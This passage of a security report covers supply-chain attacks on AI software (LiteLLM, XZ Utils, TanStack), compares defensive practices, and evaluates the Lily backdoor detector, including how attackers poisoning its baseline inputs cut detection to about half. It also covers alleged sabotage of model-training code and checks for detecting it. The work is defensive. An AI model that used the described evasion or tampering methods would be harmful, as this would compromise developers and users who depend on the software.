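(The attackers who compromised LiteLLM in March also compromised telnyx, a library for a telephone service. PyPI's timing for LiteLLM is longer than the 40 minutes or so that LiteLLM reported, and is probably better evidence because PyPI did the blocking.)

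A user who waited seven days to install XZ Utils 5.6.0 could have installed it on 2 March and used it for 27 days before the warning. To avoid that version, the user would have had to wait about five weeks before installing every update.

Waiting seven days to install a new release protects users only if somebody examines it in the meantime. If everyone waited and nobody examined the package, any malware in it would reach everyone on the eighth day. This is a real concern because users helped discover the March attack and sent PyPI 13 reports about it.

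But people can examine a package without installing it on a machine that holds valuable credentials. PyPI works with security researchers who regularly scan new uploads, and reports from researchers it trusts automatically triggered the block on telnyx. Even that took hours, and most installers don't wait that long. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. A waiting period works well if researchers can recognize the malware within a few days. It wouldn't have helped with XZ Utils, where engineers spent weeks looking at errors caused by the backdoor before Freund worked out the cause.

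Waiting also delays security fixes. Once a developer publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw in older versions, and AI agents make this faster. On 27 October LiteLLM (2026) announced a private registry that will provide fixes for the most severe flaws before their public release. The registry protects customers who have access, but fewer outsiders can inspect a release before they install it.

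PyPI advises pairing a waiting period with a tool that scans for known vulnerabilities. Two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security fixes by default. PyPI also recommends lock files, which record the exact version and a checksum (a digital fingerprint) of each package. A company with a lock file installs the same files every time until someone deliberately updates the lock file. Neither the waiting period nor the lock file covers container images, so users of LiteLLM's malicious images in October would have needed a separate rule.

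### The practices compared with the cases

In the table, "Stop" means a practice would probably have prevented the harm, and "Delay" means it would have made the attack slower, harder or easier to notice. A dash means it would have missed the attack or had nothing to act on. The entries assume that projects and users applied each practice properly, so they somewhat overstate its benefit.

| Case | Second reviewer | Reviewed source only | Independent rebuild | Attestation check | Approval before CI runs | Short-lived credentials | AI review | Seven-day wait |
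|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils 5.6.0 | Delay | Stop | Stop | Delay | – | – | Delay | – |
| Flawed Minnesota patches to the kernel | Stop | – | – | – | – | – | Delay | – |
| torchtriton (PyTorch) | – | – | – | Stop | – | – | – | Stop |
| UMT5 training bug in Transformers (accidental) | Delay | – | – | – | – | – | Delay | – |
| Fake Privacy Filter on the Hugging Face Hub | – | – | – | – | – | – | Delay | Unclear |
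| LiteLLM, March 2026 | – | – | Delay | Delay | – | Delay | – | Stop |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Delay | Delay | Delay | – | – | Stop | – | Stop |
| TanStack, May 2026 | – | – | Delay | – | Stop | – | Delay | Stop |
| myNetwork pull request | Stop | – | – | – | Delay | – | Delay | – |

The XZ Utils entry for an attestation check is only "Delay" because Jia Tan could have moved the build to a public service and obtained a genuine attestation. The attack would then have had to pass through a system that other people could inspect.

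Code review is most useful when harmful code arrives in a pull request, while waiting to install new releases helps most against malware that steals credentials immediately. None of these practices would have been certain to stop the fake Privacy Filter, because the uploader needed no approval and users chose to run the program. The UMT5 bug was an honest mistake, but most of these checks would also have missed a similar bug added deliberately.

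### Detecting backdoors automatically

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) tests a program called Lily that looks for backdoors when a contributor proposes a change and when a project publishes a release. Lily builds on fuzzing, which runs a program on a huge number of automatically generated inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. Many large projects already use fuzzing for about ten minutes after each change to look for crashes.

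While the program runs, Lily records its system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system to open a file, for example, or start another program. It raises an alarm only if both of these are true for some input:

- The new version makes a combination of system calls that it doesn't make on a collection of ordinary inputs.
- The old version doesn't make the same combination on that input.

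The first condition filters out new features that the program uses routinely, and the second filters out odd behavior that was already there. Lily then shows the reviewer the changed lines most likely to be responsible. In a reconstruction of the 2011 attack on vsFTPd, a file-transfer program, Lily reduced 1,407 lines of differences to seven, which were enough to show that the program was giving strangers remote control.

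The researchers used 13 open-source programs to test Lily on 432 harmless commits and 13 with backdoors, and on 50 harmless releases and 50 with backdoors. They ran each test 20 times for ten minutes.

| | Runs that detected the backdoor | Runs on harmless code that raised a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 233 of 260 (90%) | 17 of 8,640 (0.2%) |
| Releases | 828 of 1,000 (83%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |

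Lily detected every backdoor in at least one of its 20 runs. With only one of the two conditions, false alarms rose to between 10% and 14% for commits and between 20% and 58% for releases. Of the 43 false alarms on releases, 40 came from two updates to one sound library.

These are good results, but the sample of backdoors is small. The 50 malicious releases contained the same 13 backdoors in different versions of the programs. Only three of the backdoors reproduced real attacks, and the same research team had assembled the collection earlier. If one commit in 10,000 contained a backdoor, Lily would raise about 20 false alarms for each backdoor it caught. A maintainer could cope with that, since each alarm points to a few lines of code.

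Lily was not tested on XZ Utils and would probably have missed its backdoor, which responded only to someone with a particular private key. A fuzzer is extremely unlikely to imitate that. Kokkonis and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that code a fuzzer can't reach may attract attention. A lot of harmless code would attract attention too, because the fuzzer reached only about 32% of the code, on average, in the 337 changes they measured.

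An attacker might also tamper with the inputs Lily uses to learn what is normal. When the researchers simulated this, detection fell to 54% for commits and 46% for releases. A stricter mode restored detection but raised the false alarm rate to about 2.5% for commits and 18% for releases. The researchers suggest using that mode on a random sample of changes.

Lily looks for hidden behavior triggered by a special input. The LiteLLM malware ran every time Python started, so its system calls would have looked normal for the new version. A simple comparison of the old and new versions at startup would be better at detecting that attack. Lily would also miss a change that only makes a calculation slightly wrong, because the program would make the same system calls as before.

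### Damage to training

Wrong calculations are a particular problem for AI developers because training repeats the same operations a huge number of times, and a small error can make the finished model worse without crashing anything. Most software tests check whether a function gives the right answer on a small example, not whether a model trained for weeks is as good as it should have been. That is how the UMT5 bug stayed in Transformers for almost two months despite the library's huge test suite.

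The best-known public allegation of deliberate damage to model training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleged that an intern tampered with the code of a model-training project in June and July 2024 because the intern was dissatisfied with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August and sued in Beijing in November, seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). Insurance Journal (2024) notes that such a large claim against an intern is unusual.

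The scale of the damage is disputed. Fortune (2024) describes social media posts that put it at up to $10 million and claimed the intern had attended meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless". Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million* reports that ByteDance rejected the rumors of multimillion-dollar losses involving thousands of processors. The company said the tampering had disrupted one research project but not its official projects or other business. ByteDance had reasons to play down the damage, and the anonymous posters offered no way to check their figures. ByteDance's account of the intern's actions and motive also comes from only one side of a lawsuit.

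If the allegation is true, this kind of attack is harder to guard against than one on a public package. An intern on a training project needs access to its code and machines, and experiments fail for many innocent reasons. Researchers whose results get worse may spend weeks looking for a mistake in their own idea. To distinguish tampering from a flawed idea, another team could repeat the experiment with a clean copy of the software on machines that the first team can't change. If the second run goes well, the fault is probably in the original code or machines.

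A check that takes less computing is to train a small model briefly with the old and new versions of the software, using the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. Engineers then compare the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, after each step. A difference in the first few steps can reveal a changed calculation long before its effect would show in a finished model.

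Repeating a training run often won't produce exactly the same numbers, even when nobody has done anything wrong. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the differences grow during training, so engineers must decide how large a difference to accept. Settings that fix the order of operations make this decision easier but slow training somewhat.

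They can also check individual operations by comparing the fast version used in training with a slow, simple version run at higher precision. This works well for operations with a clear right answer, such as matrix multiplication. It helps less with changes to the order of the training data or the definition of the loss, because each calculation may still be correct.

Comparing finished models is the most direct check, but also the most expensive. Two honest runs that start from different random weights will score differently on the same test. If *s* is the typical spread of scores between honest runs (their standard deviation) and *d* is the drop that a developer wants to detect, a common rule of thumb gives the number of runs needed with each version:

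Runs ≈ 16 × (*s* ÷ *d*)²

Suppose runs without tampering vary by 0.5 points. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a one-point drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a developer would need about four runs with each version. Detecting a 0.2-point drop would take about 100 runs with each version, which a developer could afford for a small model but not for one that costs millions of dollars to train. It is therefore better to compare individual steps and operations early, and keep repeated full runs for small models.

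All these checks need a version that the developer has good reason to trust, because comparing two versions won't reveal a harmful change that both contain. Developers should also record the exact software version, settings and data order for every run. If the checks miss a harmful change and someone finds it later, developers can use these records to work out which models it affected.

### What PyTorch and Hugging Face have adopted

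By late 2026 PyTorch had publicly adopted review by a listed maintainer, approval before outsiders' code runs on its CI machines, and AI review alongside human review. It also planned a waiting period for merging changes, but not for installing releases.

PyTorch's instructions for its release scripts are written for people who have permission to upload to PyPI. Trusted Publishing is designed to make such standing permission unnecessary.

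Hugging Face has put more effort into protecting the machines that load models, through the safetensors format and malware scans of every commit on the Hub.

The Transformers project has also tried the kind of numerical check that AI training needs, using very small versions of its models. That check would have caught the UMT5 bug, but maintainers can still merge a change that fails it.
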